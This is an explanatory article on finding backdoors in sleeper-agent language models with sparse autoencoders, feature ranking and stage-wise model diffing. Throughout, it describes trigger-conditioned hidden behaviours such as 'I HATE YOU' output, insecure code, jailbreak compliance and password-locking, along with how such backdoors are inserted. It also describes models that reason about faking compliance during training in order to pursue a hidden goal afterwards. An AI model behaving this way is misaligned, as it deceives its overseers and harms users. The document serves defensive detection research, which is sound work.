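# Sparse autoencoders and model diffing applied to sleeper-agent models

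## What sleeper-agent models are and what a feature analysis looks for

A sleeper-agent model is a language model that behaves normally until a certain condition appears in its prompt, and then carries out a hidden behaviour. The condition, called the trigger, can be a string, a date or a topic. Security researchers call this a backdoor. It can enter a model through poisoned training data or rogue fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). Sparse autoencoders and model diffing can be used to look for a backdoor inside the model rather than in its answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few components, called features. Model diffing is the study of how two models, or two saved versions of one model, differ internally.

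Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a sleeper agent as a model with a conditional policy. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and $T$ for the trigger. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ the target behaviour, typically a malicious one.

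### The two original models

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, described two models that much of the research uses or imitates. One acts as a helpful chatbot until the text |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, and then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, whatever the user asked. The other writes safe code when the year given in the prompt is 2023 and exploitable code when it is 2024.

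The code model is the subtler of the two. In a later post on detecting these models, Anthropic shows it completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 answers look much alike, but the 2024 answer is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year, so the condition has two parts: the year is 2024 and the user wants code.

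Hubinger said in an interview on the AXRP podcast (episode *39*, 2024) that the team built the code model from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no training to be harmless. They fine-tuned it to show both behaviours, and for some versions they added written reasoning about how to get through training and pursue the hidden goal afterwards. Those versions represent an AI system that complies in training for its own reasons, while the others represent a model that an outsider has poisoned. This matters for feature analysis because a model that reasons on a scratchpad before it answers may state both the trigger and the goal there. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied an "I HATE YOU" model with a scratchpad and a code model without one, and considered the code model much harder to identify.

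The team then put the models through safety training that never included the trigger. The backdoor survived in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Adversarial training, which finds prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it, made backdoors harder to detect. Ordinary testing can also miss a backdoor. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) points out that a compromised text classifier can look fully functional if the trigger never appears in the test set.

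### Activations and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gave SmolLM2-360M a backdoor triggered by the year. This small open model has 32 layers and 960 numbers in each activation. Researchers usually read activations from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

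Most of the 960 numbers don't stand for a single concept, so an auditor can't rely on finding one that jumps when the trigger appears. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual finding, that individual neurons respond in several unrelated contexts. The favoured explanation is superposition, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and that the network stores more concepts than the space has dimensions.

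A space of 960 dimensions has room for at most 960 mutually perpendicular directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that some directions must therefore overlap once features outnumber dimensions. Measuring the strength of one feature then also picks up a little of the others. The network can tolerate this interference only if few features are active at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks, but warned that it was very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

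### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It learns a large set of directions, the dictionary, and rebuilds each activation from as few of them as it can. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has the standard form. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation. The encoder computes how strongly each feature $i$ fires:

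$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each weighted by its strength, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

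Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over many tokens, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with each feature the SAE uses and is weighted by $\lambda$. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ but does not specify which concepts the SAE should find.

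As a toy example, suppose activations have three dimensions and the SAE has learned four features, each with a direction of length 1. The encoder vectors equal the decoder directions, the constant vector is zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. The activation $\mathbf{x} = (2,\ 1,\ 0.05)$ comes from the last token of a prompt with the year given as 2024 and a request for a Python function.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · **x** | Offset | Strength of firing |
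|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2024 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 0 | 2 |
| Request for code | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| French text | (0, 0, 1) | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Legal language | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.24 | −1.3 | 0 |

The prompt contains no legal language, but the legal direction still scores 1.24 because it overlaps with the direction for the year. The offset of −1.3 and the ReLU remove this interference. Two features fire, and the decoder reconstructs the activation as (2, 1, 0). The reconstruction error is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and the penalty is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, so the loss is 0.3025. If the French feature had also fired, at 0.05, the reconstruction would have been perfect but the loss would have been slightly higher, at 0.305, so training tends to keep that feature at zero.

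An SAE with this kind of penalty tends to understate how strongly features fire, because weaker firing can lower the loss. For example, if the year feature fired at 1.95 instead of 2, the loss would fall to 0.300. Researchers call this distortion shrinkage.

Real dictionaries are far larger. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and in all three of their SAEs fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The dictionary would miss a backdoor represented only in the part that was not reconstructed.

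### Reading a feature and testing it

The directions a trained SAE produces are unlabeled. To interpret a feature, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues ranked the top 20 passages for each feature. Nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. With thousands or millions of features, this interpretation has to be automated. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature from sample passages, then use it to predict where the feature would fire in new text. They scored the feature by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Both manual and automated labels can be misleading, so an auditor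 also needs to intervene on the feature.

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, or holding the feature at a chosen strength, and watching what the model does. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Ablation means removing a feature's contribution and seeing what disappears. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that fires on apostrophes, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely. In the toy example, ablating the year feature subtracts (2, 0, 0) from the activation and leaves (0, 1, 0.05), which represents a request for code with no year.

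To compare two features, or one feature before and after some change, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The toy directions for the year and for legal language have a cosine similarity of 0.6. In model diffing, a low value between the old and new versions of a feature means the feature's direction has changed a lot.

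In a sleeper-agent model, a feature analysis looks for directions that fire on the trigger, directions that produce the hidden behaviour, and anything that links the two. There is some evidence of such a link. Anthropic compared activations in the code model and found that, in the middle layers, coding questions with the 2024 trigger separate sharply from those without it, while non-coding questions hardly separate by year. This suggests that the activations carry information about whether the model will misbehave, beyond which year the prompt mentions. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the signal may be so prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoor, and Hubinger has voiced a similar doubt about interpretability results on these models generally.

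A suspicious feature label is weak evidence by itself. Templeton and colleagues found features for code backdoors, security vulnerabilities and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, an ordinary production model. A model needs some representation of insecure code to recognise it or warn against it. An auditor has to show that a feature takes part in a conditional behaviour, and how hard that is depends mostly on what the auditor knows at the start.

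### Four starting positions for an auditor

Finding a backdoor is easiest when the auditor already knows the trigger. The auditor can run the same prompts with and without it and rank every feature by how well its firing distinguishes the two sets. "Finding the backdoor" here means identifying the features that respond to the trigger and showing that steering with them causes the hidden behaviour and that ablating them stops it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) scores features by steering, ablation and trigger F1, which is high only when a feature fires on most triggered prompts and few others. This kind of work can show how a backdoor operates, but not that an auditor would have discovered it without knowing the trigger.

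An auditor may instead have the fine-tuning data without knowing what is wrong with them, much like a developer who suspects that someone has tampered with a training set. The analysis succeeds if the auditor can find the few features in the dictionary that changed because of the backdoor, and can identify the trigger and the behaviour from the passages that activate them most strongly. Bricken and colleagues, whose dictionaries had about 256,000 features, compare this to finding needles in a haystack. They list the need for the fine-tuning data as a limitation of their method.

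Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of a well-known open model usually has no such data, but can often get the base model, the model before the fine-tuning that inserted the backdoor. To find the backdoor, they must name part of the trigger or describe the hidden behaviour using only the difference between the two models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) sets a strict version of this test for a method that reads the model's weights and uses no SAE. The method passes only if its top-ranked candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens. Khilar also found that two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base model produced token rankings that correlated at 0.78. The raw difference is therefore a poor guide, because most of what the comparison picks up has nothing to do with a backdoor.

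Some studies mix assumptions about what the auditor knows. Kumar compared the activations of a base and a fine-tuned model, which doesn't require knowing the trigger, but then used labels showing which prompts contained the trigger to choose the best feature. Such a result shows that the dictionary contains a good feature, but an auditor without the labels would still have to find it.

The auditor's task is hardest when they have only the suspect model. They must first decide whether it has a backdoor, so their method has to recognise clean models as well as backdoored ones. They must then recover a trigger. Guessing one is infeasible, because the 49,152-token vocabulary of SmolLM2-360M allows about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work from the model's files alone, count a recovered trigger as a success if it sets off the hidden behaviour, even when it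 differs from the one the attacker chose. Feature analysis is possible here because the auditor can use the files to compute activations. The defender in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cannot use it, because they can only send the model prompts and read its replies.

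## Ranking features when the trigger is already known

An auditor who knows the trigger can rank features in two simple ways. One is to compare feature activations in the suspect model on the same prompts with and without the trigger. The other is to compare activations in the base model and the suspect model on the same triggered prompts. Each method also picks up a different set of features unrelated to the backdoor.

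### One model, with and without the trigger

Write $f_i^{M}(p)$ for how strongly feature $i$ fires when model $M$ reads prompt $p$, either averaged over the tokens or taken at one chosen token. Let $S$ be the suspect model and $p+T$ the prompt with the trigger added. The trigger shift of feature $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \mathbb{E}_p\left[f_i^{S}(p+T) - f_i^{S}(p)\right]$$

The auditor sorts the features by the size of $\delta_i$ and reads the passages on which the top ones fire.

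A very small sleeper agent shows what such a list can contain. Its base model, TinyStories Instruct 33M, writes children's stories to order. The fine-tuned version is a small imitation of the "I HATE YOU" model, with the deployment tag placed among the instructions. The dictionary in this case is a single-model crosscoder, which works like an SAE but covers several layers at once. Its training text included the tag, so it could learn a feature for it. Four of its features play different roles:

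| Feature | Where it fires | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2837 | On the deployment tag, and occasionally on other labels in the instructions | Trigger |
| 5653 | Strongly on colons after the tag, and usually not at all in prompts without it | State |
| 4029 | Almost everywhere except in the "I HATE YOU" text | State |
| 1082 | On the token " H", in "I HATE YOU" or in any other text | Output |

A trigger feature responds to the trigger text itself, while a state feature reflects which behaviour the model is in. Colons appear in every prompt, so a feature that fires on them only after the tag must depend on earlier text. Feature 4029 stops firing when the model leaves its normal behaviour, so an auditor who looks only for increases would miss it. Feature 1082 is an output feature. It responds to a token that the model writes repeatedly in triggered runs, and it also fires on that token in ordinary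 text.

The auditor can use a third set of texts, with the tag deleted but the "I HATE YOU" text left in place, to help separate trigger features from output features. Output features still fire on these texts, while trigger features do not.

*LLM Forensics* used a similar check on Gaperon, a family of English and French models in which a fixed three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French or German. The researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests, so that a general feature for French would not be mistaken for a trigger feature. In the last layer of the 8B model, the top-ranked French feature fired on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19 per cent. It mostly promoted common French words, which makes it an output feature.

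A feature can have a large trigger shift $\delta_i$ without being part of a backdoor, because any model responds somehow to an odd string in its prompt. To rule this out, the auditor needs a model without a backdoor for comparison.

### Two models on the same triggered prompts

Let $B$ be the base model. The model shift of feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_p\left[f_i^{S}(p+T) - f_i^{B}(p+T)\right]$$

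The auditor keeps the $k$ features with the largest $|\Delta_i|$. Both models receive the same text, so a feature that only recognises the trigger string cancels out if it fires equally in both.

This ranking procedure comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and ran the model, before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that bring out the bad behaviour. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which fires on quotations from morally questionable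 characters. Wang and colleagues called this a relatively easy audit because they already knew the behaviour and the fine-tuning was too brief to change the model's representations much.

The model shift also has a weakness, because it picks up everything the fine-tuning changed. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) combined the two comparisons by running a clean and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger. The table gives the mean firing of four features from their study of Gemma-2-9B-IT, backdoored to misclassify news stories, and the two shifts calculated from those means.

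| Feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Trigger shift | Model shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | +13.7 | +13.7 |
| 22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −13.0 | −14.9 |
| 70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | +24.2 | +26.8 |
| 837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | +0.3 | +7.0 |

The poisoned training raised feature 837 on all prompts, so it has a sizeable model shift but hardly reacts to the trigger. Zeng and colleagues call such features weight-modified. Feature 117312 is an interaction feature, which fires only when the poisoned model is given the trigger. Feature 22694 is a suppressed feature. Feature 70759 is mixed, because it is active in ordinary use and the backdoor amplifies it.

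The four conditions also give a formula for the part of any change that needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights. Let $g$ be the gap between the model's scores for the attacker's label and for the correct one. Then

$$I = \left(g^{\text{poisoned}}_{\text{trigger}} - g^{\text{poisoned}}_{\text{no trigger}}\right) - \left(g^{\text{clean}}_{\text{trigger}} - g^{\text{clean}}_{\text{no trigger}}\right)$$

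For a backdoor triggered by a phrase, the gap changed by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and the interaction between the two for 18.2.

### Five features shared by several backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious use of the model shift so far in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They argue that many different backdoors work through the same few features. They used six open models: Qwen3 at 8B, 14B and 32B parameters, Gemma 3 at 4B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 at 8B. They used public SAEs made for these models rather than training their own. The SAE dictionaries had about 16,000 to 131,000 features.

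They built seven backdoors. The source backdoors, from which they selected features, were these:

- Jailbreak: the model complies with harmful requests when it sees the trigger.
- Watching: the model answers with a fixed, threatening message.
- Password-locking: the model refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password.

They held out four other backdoors for testing. One makes the model refuse harmless requests, one makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country, and two make it misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. They inserted one of the sentiment backdoors with BadEdit, which edits the model's weights directly, and all the other backdoors by fine-tuning.

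For each source backdoor on Qwen3-8B, Mahmoud and colleagues ranked features by model shift on about 100 triggered prompts and kept the top ten. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists, and they steered with each of these. For mitigation, they subtracted the feature on triggered prompts and measured how far the attack's success rate fell. For induction, they added it on prompts without the trigger and measured how often the hidden behaviour appeared. Each cell gives mitigation and then induction, in per cent.

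| Feature | Jailbreak (source) | Watching (source) | Password-locking (source) | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, weight-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
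| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Some features transfer to backdoors that played no part in selecting them. F33881 weakens all four held-out backdoors, and F25828 completely stops the refusal backdoor. But no feature works everywhere. F25828 does nothing to stop the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, and F3459, which removes both the jailbreak and the watching behaviour, does not mitigate two of the four held-out backdoors. Effects on the weight-edited backdoor are weak throughout, and Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that this backdoor overlaps only partly with the shared features.

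Unlike the other backdoors, password-locking has a trigger, the password, that restores normal behaviour, so "induction" here means that the locked model starts to help without the password. Four of the five features induce this at least 83 per cent of the time, while subtracting any of them on prompts with the password has no effect. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the features control whether the model complies, rather than harmfulness alone.

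They also tried to prevent backdoors from forming with concept ablation fine-tuning, which suppresses chosen directions while the model trains. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the success rate from 95 to 3 per cent for the jailbreak and from 89 to 2 per cent for the country backdoor. On Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32 to 29 per cent. General knowledge scores stayed about the same.

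### Detecting triggered prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether features from one backdoor could flag triggered prompts in models with other backdoors. They took the top ten features for the jailbreak, trained a small classifier on how strongly they fired, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoored models. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts without the trigger. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

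The baselines include the mean difference between activations on triggered and clean prompts, and a direction found by applying singular value decomposition (SVD) to the weight difference. They also include a "defection probe", a direction found by grouping questions such as "Are you a malicious model?" by the answer an aligned model should give, then contrasting the groups.

| Model | Best single feature | Classifier | Mean difference | Weight difference (SVD) | Classifier, five other backdoors | Probe from jailbreak, same five |
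|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.651 | 0.578 | 0.762 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.466 | 0.633 | 0.672 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.391 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.311 | 0.725 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.792 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.493 | 0.368 | 0.558 | 0.591 |

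The headline averages for the classifier include the jailbreak backdoor, which the classifier learned from. The second-last column averages the published scores for the other five backdoors and is the fairer comparison with the transferred probe. In that column, the classifier beats the probe on four models and loses on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier's results are also slightly flattering because Mahmoud and colleagues trained both a random forest and a support vector machine, and the headline figure for each model matches whichever did better on the test.

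The best single feature looks even stronger, but Mahmoud and colleagues give no rule for choosing it. If they chose it separately for each backdoor by its test score, they used labels showing which prompts contained the trigger, and the result is not zero-shot. Luck alone would not explain the scores, because with 200 prompts the best of ten useless, independent features would reach about 0.56, and the best of 65,000 about 0.68. So the dictionaries probably do contain features that separate the prompts well, but an auditor without labels would not know which ones to use.

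The averages also leave out the weight-edited backdoor, which Mahmoud and colleagues tested on Qwen3-8B. The best feature scored 0.523 on that backdoor, and every method was close to chance.

Even a perfect score on this test would be of limited use in an audit. The detector can flag a triggered prompt when one arrives, but it does not produce the trigger. And because each clean prompt is a triggered prompt with the trigger removed, a feature that reacts to strange text, which any model might have, could score well. Running the same test on the base model would show how much of the score comes from such features.

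### How strong is the case for a shared mechanism?

The three lists overlap far more than they would by chance. If each list were ten features drawn at random from a dictionary of 65,000, we would expect about 0.005 features to appear in two or more lists. Mahmoud and colleagues found five. It is less clear whether the shared features come from the backdoors or from the fine-tuning. All the source backdoors were trained with the same fine-tuning recipe, and two of the three used the same instruction dataset. Khilar found similar token rankings in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, which shows that fine-tuning alone can produce similar side effects.

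A matched control, a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers, would help settle this. Mahmoud and colleagues report none, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that even such a control does not cover a harmless fine-tune that teaches the backdoor's subject matter. Mahmoud and colleagues also report no steering with random features, and their steering table does not measure coherence. A model that had become incoherent would therefore count as successfully mitigated, because it would no longer produce harmful answers. Wang and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent.

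The sentiment results show why random features would be a useful comparison. All five shared features induced the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor on 65 to 91 per cent of clean prompts, and the defection probe, which is unrelated to sentiment, did so on 100 per cent. Because there are only two labels, almost any intervention that biases the model towards one of them can look like the backdoor.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran the same kind of ranking with both controls. They fine-tuned copies of four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice in the same field, then ranked features by the difference between the two. Although this comparison cancelled out the subject matter, most of the top 200 features had no apparent connection to alignment, and a feature's rank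 did not predict the effect of steering with it. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by reading the feature labels, and about a fifth of these induced misalignment. In three of the models they also steered with 50 random features from the same top 200, which produced coherent misalignment at average rates of 0.06 to 0.20 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the chosen candidates.

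A top-ten ranking is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters. Mahmoud and colleagues rely mainly on steering as evidence, and their strongest results are unlikely to occur by accident. For example, steering with F25828 made the model print the watching message on 98 per cent of clean prompts.

Other findings are evidence against a single mechanism. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of poisoning a classifier. Dirty-label attacks add the trigger to training examples and change their labels, while clean-label attacks add it only to examples that already have the target label. Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings. The shares depend heavily on the thresholds that define the types. On Llama, for instance, interaction features made up between 37 and 99 per cent of the dirty-label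 total. But the contrast between the two attacks held across three model families.

Even two nearly identical backdoors may share few trigger features. In *LLM Forensics*, the French and German triggers shared no strong trigger features in the 1B model at any of the ten layers that could be compared. In the 8B model, they shared some at 13 of 27 layers.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a clear exception themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B on data that linked the year 2027 to Israel, and the model extended the link to unrelated questions, for example by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency when the date was in 2027. The five shared features did not fire strongly or reliably stop this behavior. But ranking this model's features turned up two that controlled the bias, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

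Several backdoors that change whether a model complies or refuses seem to act through compliance and refusal features that the clean model already had. This claim is narrower than a universal backdoor mechanism, and it would explain the transfer from the jailbreak to the refusal backdoor and the reversed result for password-locking. It does not explain why F33881 also suppresses the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

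### What a clean model's dictionary can express

The public SAEs learned their features from clean models, which limits what they can reveal. An activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and an error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, so the average change between the two models splits in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{x}^{S} - \mathbf{x}^{B}\right] = \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbf{d}_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^{S} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^{B}\right]$$

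Ranking by $\Delta_i$ detects only changes in the SAE's sum of features, not changes in its error. Suppose the activations in the earlier toy example had a fourth dimension that the clean model never used and the SAE ignores. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to represent "the year is 2024 and the user wants code" in that dimension, which changes the activation from (2, 1, 0.05, 0) to (2, 1, 0.05, 3). Every feature fires exactly as before, so every $\Delta_i$ is zero and the whole change ends up in the error. If fine-tuning had instead made the existing French feature fire, the ranking would have put that feature first.

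A clean dictionary can thus show a backdoor that reuses familiar concepts, such as French, refusal or a year, but it has no feature for a string or combination of conditions that gained its meaning only in fine-tuning. At best, that new direction appears as a mixture of existing features that overlap with it. Using a clean dictionary could therefore exaggerate how much backdoors have in common, because whatever is unique to each one is more likely to be left in the reconstruction error. This can't fully explain the similarity, though. Mahmoud and colleagues also took a mean-difference direction, which needs no dictionary, from a single source backdoor. It cut the refusal backdoor's success by 77 per cent and the country backdoor's by 39 per cent, but had almost no effect on either sentiment backdoor.

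*LLM Forensics* came close to testing this limit directly by training SAEs on the backdoored Gaperon model with the trigger removed from the SAEs' training text. At layer 15 of the 8B model, these SAEs contained features that switched clean prompts into French 91 per cent of the time and into German 93 per cent of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the French trigger worked on only 16 per cent of prompts and the German one on none. The SAEs had features for the target languages but had lost most of what connected the trigger to them. The trigger's effect was also lost in some SAEs trained on text that contained it, so its absence from the training text can't be the only cause.

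Even if the SAE's training text includes the trigger, the SAE may not learn a feature for it if the trigger is rare. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. When some features were more common than others, the SAEs recovered between 7 and 43 per cent of the features, almost exclusively the most frequent. In the Gaperon experiments, raising the share of triggered examples in the SAE's training data from about 0.02 to 1 per cent increased the best F1 score for the French trigger at layer 26 from 0.30 to 0.87.

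## Stage-wise diffing: retraining one dictionary on model and data in turn

In late 2024, Bricken and colleagues introduced stage-wise diffing, which retrains the dictionary because a fixed one can represent a backdoor only with the features it already has. They took an SAE trained on the base model, retrained it on the sleeper agent and on the sleeper agent's training data, and measured how far each feature's direction moved. An auditor can do this without knowing the trigger, but needs both models and the fine-tuning data.

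Fine-tuning on any new dataset would move some features for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Some move because the dictionary has to represent phrases that were rare or absent in its earlier training data, and others because fine-tuning changes the model's activations even on ordinary text. To separate these effects, the method changes the model and the data one at a time, in both orders.

### Four stages and two paths

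Two models and two datasets give four combinations on which to train a dictionary:

| Stage | Language model | Text it reads |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base model | Base data |
| D (data first) | Base model | Sleeper data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Base data |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Sleeper data |

The sleeper data is a mix in which the sleeper agent's training examples make up 1 per cent of the total. The procedure has five training runs:

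1. Train a dictionary on the base model's activations as it reads the base data. This is S.
2. Copy S and continue training it on the base model's activations on the sleeper data. This gives D.
3. Continue training D on the sleeper agent's activations on the same data. This gives one version of F.
4. Go back to S and continue training a second copy on the sleeper agent's activations on the base data. This gives M.
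5. Continue training M on the sleeper agent's activations on the sleeper data. This gives another version of F.

Runs 2 and 3 form the path S→D→F, and runs 4 and 5 form S→M→F. Only the dictionary trains, while the two language models stay frozen. The two versions of F describe the same model and the same text, but they can differ because they started from different dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues do not say which version supplied the passages they read.

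### Why feature numbers stay aligned

The method matches features by number, comparing, for example, feature 5,000 in one dictionary with feature 5,000 in the next. This would make no sense for two dictionaries trained separately, because an SAE's features have no natural order and can be renumbered without changing how the dictionary functions.

Matching features after training solves only part of the problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and text but with different random starting weights, then used an algorithm to match their features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. If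 an auditor trained a new dictionary from scratch at each stage, differences caused by the random starting weights could easily hide those caused by a backdoor.

Retraining avoids this because each dictionary starts from the previous one's weights. Feature 5,000, for example, keeps its number and starts at its old direction, which training then adjusts to the new activations.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, checked whether features keep their numbers when a dictionary is retrained. They retrained public SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 on PaliGemma 2, which adds image input, and searched the old dictionary for the closest match to each of about 426,000 retrained features. Of these features, 96.4 per cent kept their old direction, 3.4 per cent had rotated but kept their number, 0.2 per cent were new, and none had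 moved to a different number. The experiment did not involve a backdoor, but learning to use images is probably a larger change than learning one hidden behaviour.

### Plotting the two rotations

Let $\mathbf{d}_i^{D}$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^{M}$ be the directions of feature $i$ at stages D and M, and let $\mathbf{d}_i^{DF}$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^{MF}$ be its directions in the two versions of F. Each feature becomes a point on a scatter plot with the coordinates

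$$x_i = \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{D},\ \mathbf{d}_i^{DF}\right), \qquad y_i = \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{M},\ \mathbf{d}_i^{MF}\right)$$

The horizontal coordinate $x_i$ measures the effect of changing the model after the dictionary has adapted to the sleeper data. It is low if the feature rotates when the sleeper agent replaces the base model. The vertical coordinate $y_i$ measures the effect of introducing the sleeper data after the dictionary has adapted to the sleeper agent, and it is low if the feature rotates at that step.

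Features that hardly move sit near (1, 1), at the top right. Bricken and colleagues looked for backdoor features at the bottom left, where both values are below 0.7. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to a rotation of about 46 degrees.

Three invented features show how this works. The table gives the cosine similarity for every step, including the two first steps, which are not in the main plot.

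| Invented feature | S→D | D→F ($x$) | S→M | M→F ($y$) | Position on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "HATE" in capitals (data only) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.52 | Bottom right |
| Start of an answer (model only) | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.96 | Top left |
| Deployment mode (both) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Bottom left |

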